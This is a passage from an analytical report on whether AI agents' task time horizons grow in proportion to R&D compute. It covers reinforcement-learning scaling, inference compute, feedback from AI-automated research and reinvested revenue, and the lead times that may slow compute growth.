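The term ε is necessary because growth in total compute is an average of g_C and g_E, weighted by their shares of the total. If experiments take 90% of the compute, its growth mostly reflects growth in experimental compute. The horizon equation, however, gives growth in training compute a weight of 1 and growth in experimental compute a weight of λ/β, or 0.95. Slow growth in training compute then has little effect on the total but a large effect on the horizon.

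The error disappears if either factor is zero, and Whitfill and colleagues consider both conditions plausible. The spending data are evidence against one of them. For s_E to equal 0.95 × s_C, final runs would have to take 51% of R&D compute, several times the share in Epoch's estimates. Idle chips can't explain a gap that large, because a dollar spent on final training would then have to buy more than nine times as much computation as a dollar spent on research. In another appendix, Whitfill and colleagues themselves assume a training share of one tenth.

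At a 90/10 split, the first factor is 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.8, and with MiniMax's share it is still 0.56. Because this factor is large, the error is small only if training and experimental compute grow at similar rates. The table shows what happens if they don't, for a developer whose R&D compute grows by 1.35 log points a year and who currently uses 10% of it for final runs.

| g_C | g_E | ε | Growth of effective compute | Horizon doubling time |
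|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 1.24 | +0.85 | 3.48 | 5.3 months |
| 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 | 2.63 | 7.0 months |
| 0.675 | 1.425 | −0.60 | 2.03 | 9.0 months |
| 0 | 1.50 | −1.21 | 1.43 | 12.9 months |

Horizon growth is 46% lower in the last row than in the second, although total R&D compute grows equally fast in both. The fast growth in the first row can't last, because training's share of total R&D compute would keep rising and can't exceed 100%.

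The 51% figure is also the best long-run split in this model. A developer that moved from a 10% training share to a 50% share would eventually have about 2.9 times as much effective compute from the same total, and a horizon 1.6 times as long. Developers presumably have reasons for passing up this gain. One likely reason is that larger models cost more to run for customers, which discourages very large final runs. Another is that some spending outside final runs, such as on synthetic data, improves the released model directly.

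Higher returns to research could also justify spending so much on experiments, but they can't be the whole explanation. A 90/10 split would be best only if λ/β were 9. That would put c at about 4.5, whereas OpenAI's compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding, but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive.

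In the article's round-number illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could give the same overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining. This tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

GPT-5 is a clear counterexample to the claim that horizon growth requires growth in training compute. It fits the claim about R&D compute better, since OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's choice of a smaller model also suggests that experiments were a constraint. According to Epoch AI, post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experimental compute, or more time, than OpenAI had while its rivals were pulling ahead in coding.

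But the equation explains only a small part of the improvement. Suppose OpenAI's R&D compute tripled over the year and, purely for illustration, the compute for its final run halved. If the final run initially used 10% of R&D compute, experimental compute would rise 3.3-fold. Effective compute would then grow by −0.69 + 0.95 × 1.19, or about 0.43 log points, and the horizon would become 22% longer. On METR's recent trends, horizons grow at least sevenfold in a year. The new post-training methods suddenly raised algorithmic efficiency by much more than the steady-state equation predicts from a year's growth in experimental compute.

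GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most other state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 also used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. That means growth of at most 0.44 log points a year. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but the models they produced were not always the best. Developers had the facilities for bigger runs, since the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

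For the leading models, ε was therefore probably negative in the same years that growth in time horizons sped up. Under the equation, slow growth in training compute should have slowed the growth in time horizons.

### Compute growth since 2024

METR's data show horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, or growing about 7-fold and 17-fold a year. If c is between 0.89 and 1, R&D compute would have had to grow 7- to 9-fold a year to produce the slower trend and 17- to 25-fold to produce the faster one. The next table compares these trends with estimates of compute growth.

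| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | since 2023 | 6.9× | 1.93 |
| Time horizon | since 2024 | 17× | 2.85 |
| OpenAI, all compute | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1× | 1.42 |
| OpenAI, R&D compute | 2024 to 2025 | about 3× | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, spending on R&D compute and internal use | first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 4.9× | 1.60 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide | since 2022 | 3.3× | 1.19 |
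| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide | since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.92 |

In total, OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). R&D compute grew more slowly because its share of compute spending fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. Applying those shares to the year-end totals gives roughly threefold growth in R&D compute in 2025. That may be too high, since OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose only 1.8-fold.

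The Anthropic row relies on the company's stock market filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on training, research and internal use of its Claude models in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.9 billion a year later. Computation probably grew faster than spending because chips keep improving. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year while its computing power has roughly quadrupled. If Anthropic also got a third more computation per dollar each year, its R&D compute grew about 6.6-fold over the year, close to the slower of the two horizon trends.

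That is the best match between compute and horizons in the recent data, but it covers one year at one company, and running Claude internally is inference, which the equation doesn't count as R&D compute.

Global sales are a weaker guide to how much compute the leading developers used. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives the estimate of 3.3-fold growth since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the 2.5-fold estimate since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so OpenAI's compute could grow faster than the world total if its share rose.

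The older figure is higher partly because it includes 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year. The faster horizon growth could be partly a delayed effect of that surge. With c between 0.89 and 1, sixfold growth in compute would raise horizons by 1.6 to 1.8 log points a year, not far below METR's rate since 2023. But then horizon growth should have slowed once sales growth fell to 2.5-fold, and METR's trend instead became steeper. OpenAI's capacity also grew faster in 2025 than in 2024.

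If R&D compute at the leading developers grew by about 1.4 log points a year, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has been about 1.4 since 2023 and about 2 since 2024. From 2018 to 2025, the ratio was close to 1. Something other than faster compute growth must explain most of the difference, unless METR's estimate of recent horizon growth is badly wrong.

### Reinforcement learning from a small base

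Epoch AI's article attributes the faster growth to developers scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing. When reinforcement learning took only 1% of a training run's compute, they could multiply it many times without making the whole run much larger. The article cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, or by 6.9 log points a year. Tripling it was at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

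The estimated growth in reinforcement learning is large enough to explain the acceleration. METR's faster trend exceeds the long-run trend by about 1.66 log points a year. With a γ of 0.454, that difference requires an extra 3.7 log points of effective compute a year, a little over half of what reinforcement learning would add at the estimated pace.

But reinforcement learning can't get much more growth from its small base, because at that pace its compute would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to an equal amount in only eight months. If reinforcement learning has the same elasticity as pretraining, this 100-fold increase would make the horizon about eight times as long (100^0.454). Between the first reasoning models in September 2024 and METR's January 2026 update, the faster trend would have lifted horizons to about nine times the level that the long-run trend predicts. The two multiples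 may be close partly by luck, since nobody has established that the two elasticities are equal.

Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of a training run, tripling its compute means tripling most of the run's compute. Horizon growth should then fall back towards its old ratio to compute growth, though from a higher level. If this explanation is right, the proportionality claim still holds in the long run, and extending the 89-day trend would predict much too fast a rise in horizons. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that the rapid scaling probably couldn't last much more than a year.

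Even so, the episode is a problem for the claim. Horizons became several times longer without any unusual growth in compute, and the model doesn't predict how often developers will find an opportunity like this. Some horizon growth would be unaffected by a compute slowdown if such opportunities appeared every few years regardless of compute. But if finding them takes large experiments, as the history of GPT-5 suggests, slower compute growth would make them rarer, and the claim would be closer to true.

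### More inference compute per task

Reasoning models also use more compute when they run, because they generate long chains of intermediate text before answering or acting. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI scaling, argues that this inference scaling has produced most of the recent gains. Ryan Greenblatt has challenged this. If Ord is right, progress should slow when longer runs become too expensive.

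His explanation requires agents to use more compute than before on tasks of the same length. A rise in inference compute per task is not enough to show this, because the tasks may also have become longer. An agent that uses ten times as much compute on a task that takes people ten times as long has not become more expensive relative to human labour. The cleanest test would be to compare old and new models on the same tasks with the same inference budget.

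Whitfill and colleagues' equation leaves inference compute out. If K is the inference compute an agent uses on a task of given length, and κ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to it, the equation becomes:

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A) + κ × g_K

If K grew tenfold a year, for example, a κ of about 0.3 would explain METR's trend since 2023, and a κ of about 0.7 the trend since 2024. Halving the growth of R&D compute would then cut horizon growth by less than half, because the last term would be unaffected. A general shortage of chips would also limit the compute available for running models, so proportionality could hold for total compute even though it failed for R&D compute.

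Some evidence suggests that supply could limit how long inference per task keeps rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Epoch AI also found that inference capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Even at that faster rate, the number of tasks agents could do would roughly halve each year if inference per task rose tenfold annually.

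During such a shortage, METR could keep measuring longer horizons for some time, because running its tasks takes a tiny part of the world's computing capacity. Most users would face the higher cost much sooner, so the measured horizon could keep rising after growth in the horizon that customers can afford had slowed.

Inference scaling is hard to separate from reinforcement learning in the existing data. Models learn to make good use of long reasoning through reinforcement learning, so developers increased both at about the same time.

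### Faster algorithmic progress or faulty measurement

Algorithms in general may also have started to improve faster, but they would have to improve implausibly fast to explain the whole acceleration. If training compute grew by 1.35 log points a year and γ is 0.454, algorithmic efficiency must have risen about 18-fold a year to produce METR's trend since 2023, and about 140-fold a year to produce the trend since 2024. Scher's estimate of 20-fold a year, the highest discussed earlier, would be only just enough to explain the trend since 2023. The required gains would be even larger if we used the best models' training compute, which grew more slowly.

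A higher elasticity would reduce the progress required. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a γ of 0.53 would account for the trend since 2023. That value is within the loose range that Whitfill and colleagues' results allow. The trend since 2024 would need a γ of 0.78, which is well outside that range.

Whether faster algorithmic progress supports the claim depends on its source. Experimental compute growing by 1.4 log points a year could sustain tenfold annual progress if λ/β were about 1.6. In that case, c would be higher than Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and horizon growth would still slow in proportion to compute growth. If the extra progress came from more researchers, better data or AI systems that help with research, a compute slowdown would have less effect.

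Some of the acceleration could come from how horizons are measured rather than from faster progress. METR's change of task suite alone made the recent trend steeper, and METR has human completion times for few of the longest tasks. If measurement errors explained all of the acceleration, the true ratio of horizon growth to compute growth would still be close to 1, and the recent data would not be evidence against proportionality.

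That seems unlikely, because Epoch AI's capabilities index, which does not use task lengths, also points to a real change. Since the first reasoning models came out, the index's top score has risen more than twice as fast as the top score among models without reasoning. This difference also suggests that the change came from reinforcement learning and inference rather than from a general improvement in algorithms, which should have helped both kinds of model. But developers have probably put less effort into models without reasoning since 2024, which weakens this evidence.

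### Evidence from 2026

If the small base of reinforcement learning explains the acceleration, horizon growth should have begun to slow in 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was about 12 hours. If horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months, they would have reached about 24 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The second-hand report that Astra's horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours, implies a doubling time of about four months over that period. This is only weak evidence that growth had not returned to its old pace, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain.

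Compute growth has also sped up. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the first nine months of 2026 were 329% higher than a year earlier, or about 4.3 times as high. Subtracting the first-half figures shows that third-quarter costs were about 4.8 times as high as a year earlier, up from 3.8 times in the first half. Faster compute growth may therefore have replaced reinforcement learning as a reason for fast horizon growth. If c is 1, growth in Anthropic's R&D compute at the rough estimate of 6.6-fold a year would double horizons every 4.4 months.

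OpenAI's growth is harder to explain that way. Its computing power quadrupled in 2025. Even if its R&D compute grew as fast as the total, with a c of 1 time horizons would double every six months, and Astra's reported horizon suggests faster growth. Without figures for how much compute OpenAI used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, outsiders can't tell whether Astra benefited from a larger training run, better methods or more inference on each task.

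## When AI research by AI, or reinvested revenue, changes the link

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, which may also have sped up horizon growth since 2024. The derivation assumes no such effect. If AI systems become productive enough as researchers, time horizons could keep growing at the old pace, or faster, even if compute growth slows. More capable models also earn money and attract investment, and developers spend much of it on compute, so compute growth is partly a result of better models as well as a cause of them.

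### What AI labour does to the equation

Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. If so, even a million AI systems as good as a developer's best researcher would not speed up that progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and expect their model to be accurate only while it holds.

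Developers' spending suggests that labour has a weight of about a third in AI research, so AI systems that add to that labour should have some effect. Suppose a developer finds a method that raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%. Its next models are slightly more capable researchers, which eventually raises efficiency by a further φ%. That gain improves research again, and so on. If φ is 0.5, the gains add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2%.

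Larger training runs also make models more capable, so they start the same loop. In the steady state, algorithmic efficiency then grows at

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E + φ × (g_C + g_A)

Adding g_C to both sides and solving for g_C + g_A gives the growth rate of effective compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, horizon growth is

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_(E+C) / (1 − φ)

This is the original equation divided by 1 − φ. As long as φ is constant and below 1, horizon growth is still proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth still halves horizon growth, but the ratio between them is higher. If φ is 1, there is no steady state, and algorithmic progress speeds up even if compute and staff stop growing.

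φ is unlikely to stay constant as AI systems take over more of the research. The table shows long-run doubling times for different values of φ, starting from a ratio of 0.89 without feedback.

| φ | Ratio of horizon growth to compute growth | Doubling time, compute growing 1.35 log points a year | Doubling time, compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 6.9 months | 13.8 months |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 5.2 months | 10.4 months |
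| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 months | 6.9 months |
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 1.7 months | 3.5 months |

If φ rose from 0 to 0.5 while compute growth halved, horizons would keep doubling at the same rate as before. A forecast that assumes a constant ratio of horizon growth to compute growth could therefore fail long before any self-sustaining acceleration begins.

AI systems that do AI research also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI systems grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Slower compute growth would limit how many AI researchers a developer could run, and these systems would compete with experiments for the same hardware. If experiments became the bottleneck, additional AI labour would achieve progressively less, and φ would fall.

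### A threshold of 15% per index point

Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the loop as a product of three elasticities. In the notation used here:

φ = (λ/β) × u × s

λ/β is the return to research. u is the proportional rise in research effort when AI capability rises by one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and s is the number of index points gained from one log point of algorithmic efficiency. Progress accelerates on its own if the product exceeds 1.

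With their values of 1 for λ/β and 6.5 for s, the loop sustains itself if u is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One index point is the gap between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. By this estimate, Anthropic would be past the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or 0.087 per point, which gives a φ of about 0.56.

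A φ of 0.56 would raise the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth from 0.89 to 2.0, about the ratio seen since 2024. The match is probably a coincidence. The estimate assumes φ was close to zero at the start of the period, and the growth of reinforcement learning from a small base could also explain the acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues write that they have "almost no evidence" for u. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and note that research output rises by a different factor than researchers' speed, because research also needs compute. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would imply only 4% per point. The staff were also rating Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points end at a different model's score.

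An average over 16 points could also understate u for today's models. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, u would be 17%, just over the threshold.

The other two elasticities are also uncertain. This table shows how the result changes with each of them, keeping u at 0.087.

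| Assumption | Threshold for u | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 1.2 |
| An index point takes about twice as much effective compute (s = 3.4) | 29% | 0.29 |
| Both changes | 14% | 0.62 |

Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold progress, and with that figure alone the loop would already be self-sustaining. The lower s comes from adjusting for newer models' better algorithms when measuring how the index rises with compute. Cunningham and colleagues also leave the recent growth in AI labour out of research inputs. Including it would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. The calibration therefore can't establish which side of the threshold AI research is on. In a METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

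Another way to estimate u is from spending. If a developer minimises its costs, the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3, which measures the extent to which better models can replace more copies of a model. For u to reach 0.15, running AI researchers would have to account for at least half of all research spending. Developers don't publish the actual share, and the exponent relies on work from 2023.

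### Why an acceleration might not last

Automating research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because progress would still slow down if new ideas got harder to find faster than AI research improved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes this balance as a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic. It compares the research productivity that each improvement adds with the productivity lost because the next improvement is harder. In this model, more compute or money can speed up progress without raising the number, so a fast trend doesn't show that AI systems are driving it.

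The number can be above 1 before anyone can see an acceleration, and can fall below 1 later as the remaining ideas get harder. It can also be above 1 for the industry while it is below 1 for every developer, because developers benefit from each other's discoveries. An estimate based on Anthropic alone could miss this.

Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect short growth spurts. Suppose training depends on two processes whose computing costs add up, and AI systems can improve only one of them. If each accounts for half the cost, making the improvable one ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and even eliminating its cost cuts the total by only 50%. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

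Progress may also accelerate only on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, because AI systems can try many solutions and keep the best. Most of METR's tasks are of this kind. Measured time horizons could therefore grow faster than expected from compute growth alone, while AI systems improved much more slowly at work that requires judgement.

### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

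Tadepalli divides AI progress in research into capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency, the work they do on those tasks per unit of inference compute. In his model, which holds compute and human staff fixed, both kinds of progress must be fast enough to sustain an acceleration.

If AI systems become more efficient but not more capable, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI systems can't do. For example, if AI systems could do half of all research tasks, then with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, even unlimited AI labour would increase research output at most about sixfold. If AI systems become more capable but not more efficient, a developer has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more and more tasks.

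Each condition compares a rate of progress with the growth rate of research staff, which he puts at 0.86 log points a year. Efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year, so its return is 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07, just above the required value of 1.

He estimates capability from time horizons. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon would let AI systems do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This assumes that research work divides between short and long tasks roughly as METR's tasks do. Counting only the horizon growth he attributes to algorithms, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

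Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws, and in another 37%, only efficiency grows too slowly. He states that the 49% "is not the probability" of an acceleration, because it depends on his choice of ranges and on a simplified model. The result is most sensitive to efficiency growth. Both conditions hold in 85% of the draws where efficiency growth is in the fastest fifth, and in none where it is in the slowest fifth.

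Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute, which is its most important limitation for the proportionality claim. It leaves out any shortage of training or experimental compute, so his result can't show whether AI labour would overcome the bottleneck that Whitfill and colleagues assume. Leaving out experiments also affects the calibration, because he credits past progress to staff growth alone. Ho and Whitfill's average of staff and compute growth at OpenAI is 1.15 log points a year. Dividing by that instead of his 0.86 lowers the efficiency return to 0.80, which is too low for an acceleration.

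The two calibrations also cover different periods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI systems have contributed so far, while Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress is heading as a smaller share of tasks needs people. The loop may be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later.

### Evidence from inside AI developers

Most evidence on how much AI systems contribute to AI research comes from their developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity and that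 the true gain was probably somewhat below fourfold.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company divided the work into 378 categories and rated how far AI systems had taken over each one. It published only the totals, which outsiders can't check.

Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

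A METR experiment on a similar task suggests the opposite. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, in a public contest where people had already found many improvements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found some gains cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding more, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. AI systems may therefore be very good at finding easy gains but unable to sustain research once those are gone.

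The best outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

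AI would then be responsible for about a 1.7-fold speed-up, which corresponds to a φ of roughly 0.4 in the equation above. This φ is a little lower than the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, though the feedback may not have had its full effect yet.

Estimates of the total acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

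Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

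METR's finding is about training compute, so it is not evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' claim about total R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the logarithm of the speed-up. Applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute about 44% to AI, and φ would be nearer 0.3.

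New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Reasoning models explain the acceleration since 2024 better than they explain METR's result, because the first ones appeared about a year before October 2025 and already contributed to the earlier growth rate.

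### How revenue pays for compute

AI labour changes how much time horizons grow for a given growth in compute, while revenue affects how fast compute grows. A developer with a better model can charge more for it, win more customers and raise more money from investors, then buy more chips for the next model.

Cunningham and colleagues include reinvested revenue in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They add up the strengths of three loops: the research loop, a loop in which revenue buys training compute and data, and a loop in which revenue buys compute for experiments and AI researchers. Progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. The loop through training compute works even if algorithms never improve.

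They have not yet estimated the strength of the money loops, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Each year, AI developers' revenue has roughly tripled, a rise of 1.1 log points, and the top index score has risen by 14 points. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, each index point raised revenue by about 8%. If training compute grows in proportion to revenue, and each log point of compute adds 6.5 index points, this loop has a strength of about 0.5.

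Adding this to the 0.56 for research would bring the total above 1. Both figures are probably too high, since staff overestimate their productivity and revenue also grows as more people adopt existing models. The calculation is weak evidence of an acceleration, but it suggests that the money loop could be about as strong as the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect the money loop to work more slowly.

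If time horizons grew faster because developers bought more compute, that would be consistent with the proportionality claim, since compute and horizons would speed up together. But if longer horizons also lead investors to buy more compute, the claim is harder to establish from past data. Suppose compute had no effect on time horizons, which grew by 1.19 log points a year because of ideas that needed no compute. If every 1% increase in the horizon led investors to buy 1.13% more compute, compute would grow by 1.35 log points a year. Both rates match those observed from 2019 to 2025, so a chart of the two would look the same as if compute had caused all of the progress.

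The comparison of Llama and Qwen models rules out this extreme case by showing that larger training runs do lengthen horizons. Models in one family differ in size because their developer planned several sizes, not because the smaller models earned enough to pay for the larger ones, so the estimate of γ is largely free of the problem. The doubt concerns the half of horizon growth that comes from better algorithms. Algorithmic progress and experimental compute may have grown together partly because progress attracted the money for experiments.

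Knowing whether compute or capability grew first would not show which caused the other. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers pay for compute mostly with money from investors who expect future profits, not with current revenue. Investors may fund a data centre in 2024 because they expect better algorithms to make the models of 2026 very useful. Compute would then grow before capability, even though the expected improvement in algorithms was the reason for buying it.

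### How a slowdown could feed on itself

The feedback loop between revenue and compute also works in reverse. If compute growth slows, models improve more slowly. This reduces revenue growth and makes investors less willing to pay for the next round of chips, which slows compute growth further.

Suppose that the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is 0.89 and, purely for illustration, that each extra log point of horizon growth adds 0.5 log points to compute growth. A financing problem initially cuts compute growth by 0.3 log points a year, from 1.35 to 1.05. Horizon growth then falls by 0.27, which cuts compute growth by another 0.13, and so on. Compute growth eventually falls to about 0.81, a total drop 1.8 times the initial cut, and horizon growth falls from 1.20 to 0.72.

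Compute growth and horizon growth both fall by 40% in this example, so they remain proportional. However, applying the ratio to the initial cut alone would predict only a 22% fall in horizon growth. A forecast that treats compute growth as independent of AI progress can therefore be too optimistic even if the ratio is exactly right.

The strength of this effect depends on what causes the slowdown. In a chip shortage, developers want more chips than manufacturers can supply, so a modest fall in revenue would hardly change how many they get. The effect would be much stronger if investors lost confidence.

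Restrictions on selling AI models could also slow compute growth without limiting chips or research directly. Cunningham and colleagues expect that even minor obstacles to deployment would reduce revenue growth and the compute it pays for. They also cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Cancelling a data centre reduces compute directly, and if the resulting models are less useful, the developer also has less money for the next data centre.

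## How slower compute growth becomes years of delay

If growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute, a forecaster can convert any compute projection into one for time horizons. The delay to a milestone, such as a one-month horizon, depends on when compute growth slows, how much the growth rate falls, and how many times the horizon must still double at that point. Whitfill and colleagues took their compute projection from OpenAI's spending plans of September 2025. Since then, OpenAI has raised those plans several times, and AI systems have reached much longer horizons.

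### Why compute growth may slow

Larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated lead times for investments of different sizes, measured from planning a new AI model to deploying it.

| What a developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
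| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

They conclude that lead times grow by roughly a year with each tenfold increase in compute, though they also mention eight months and consider four months plausible.

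Long lead times slow compute growth only if investors wait for the results of one expansion before funding the next. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how much money the resulting models make, and only then decide on the next increase. Longer lead times would therefore delay each decision. If investors instead ordered the next ten years of data centres today, each would open late, but each could still be several times larger than the one before.

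At the growth rate Edelman and Ho used, 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI's $15 billion worth of compute would have grown to $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it to reach $1 trillion around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so computing power would grow faster than spending.

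So far, investors have been less cautious than this argument assumes. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for chips alone, and Broadcom, which benefits from the chip sales, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that. Investors in the unprotected part asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. Broadcom and two investment firms want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing systems in this way through 2028. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

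Construction plans don't show a sharp slowdown before 2028 either. The largest data centre in May 2026 had the computing power of about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion should have the power of 3.7 million in January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest data centre would double about every eight and a half months, compared with every seven months since August 2024. In 2025, Edelman and Ho gave Hyperion's expected date as late 2029 or 2030, so construction may be going faster than planned. However, the 2028 date might refer to only part of the site.

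The size of the economy is a more serious limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates their combined share was 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world total.

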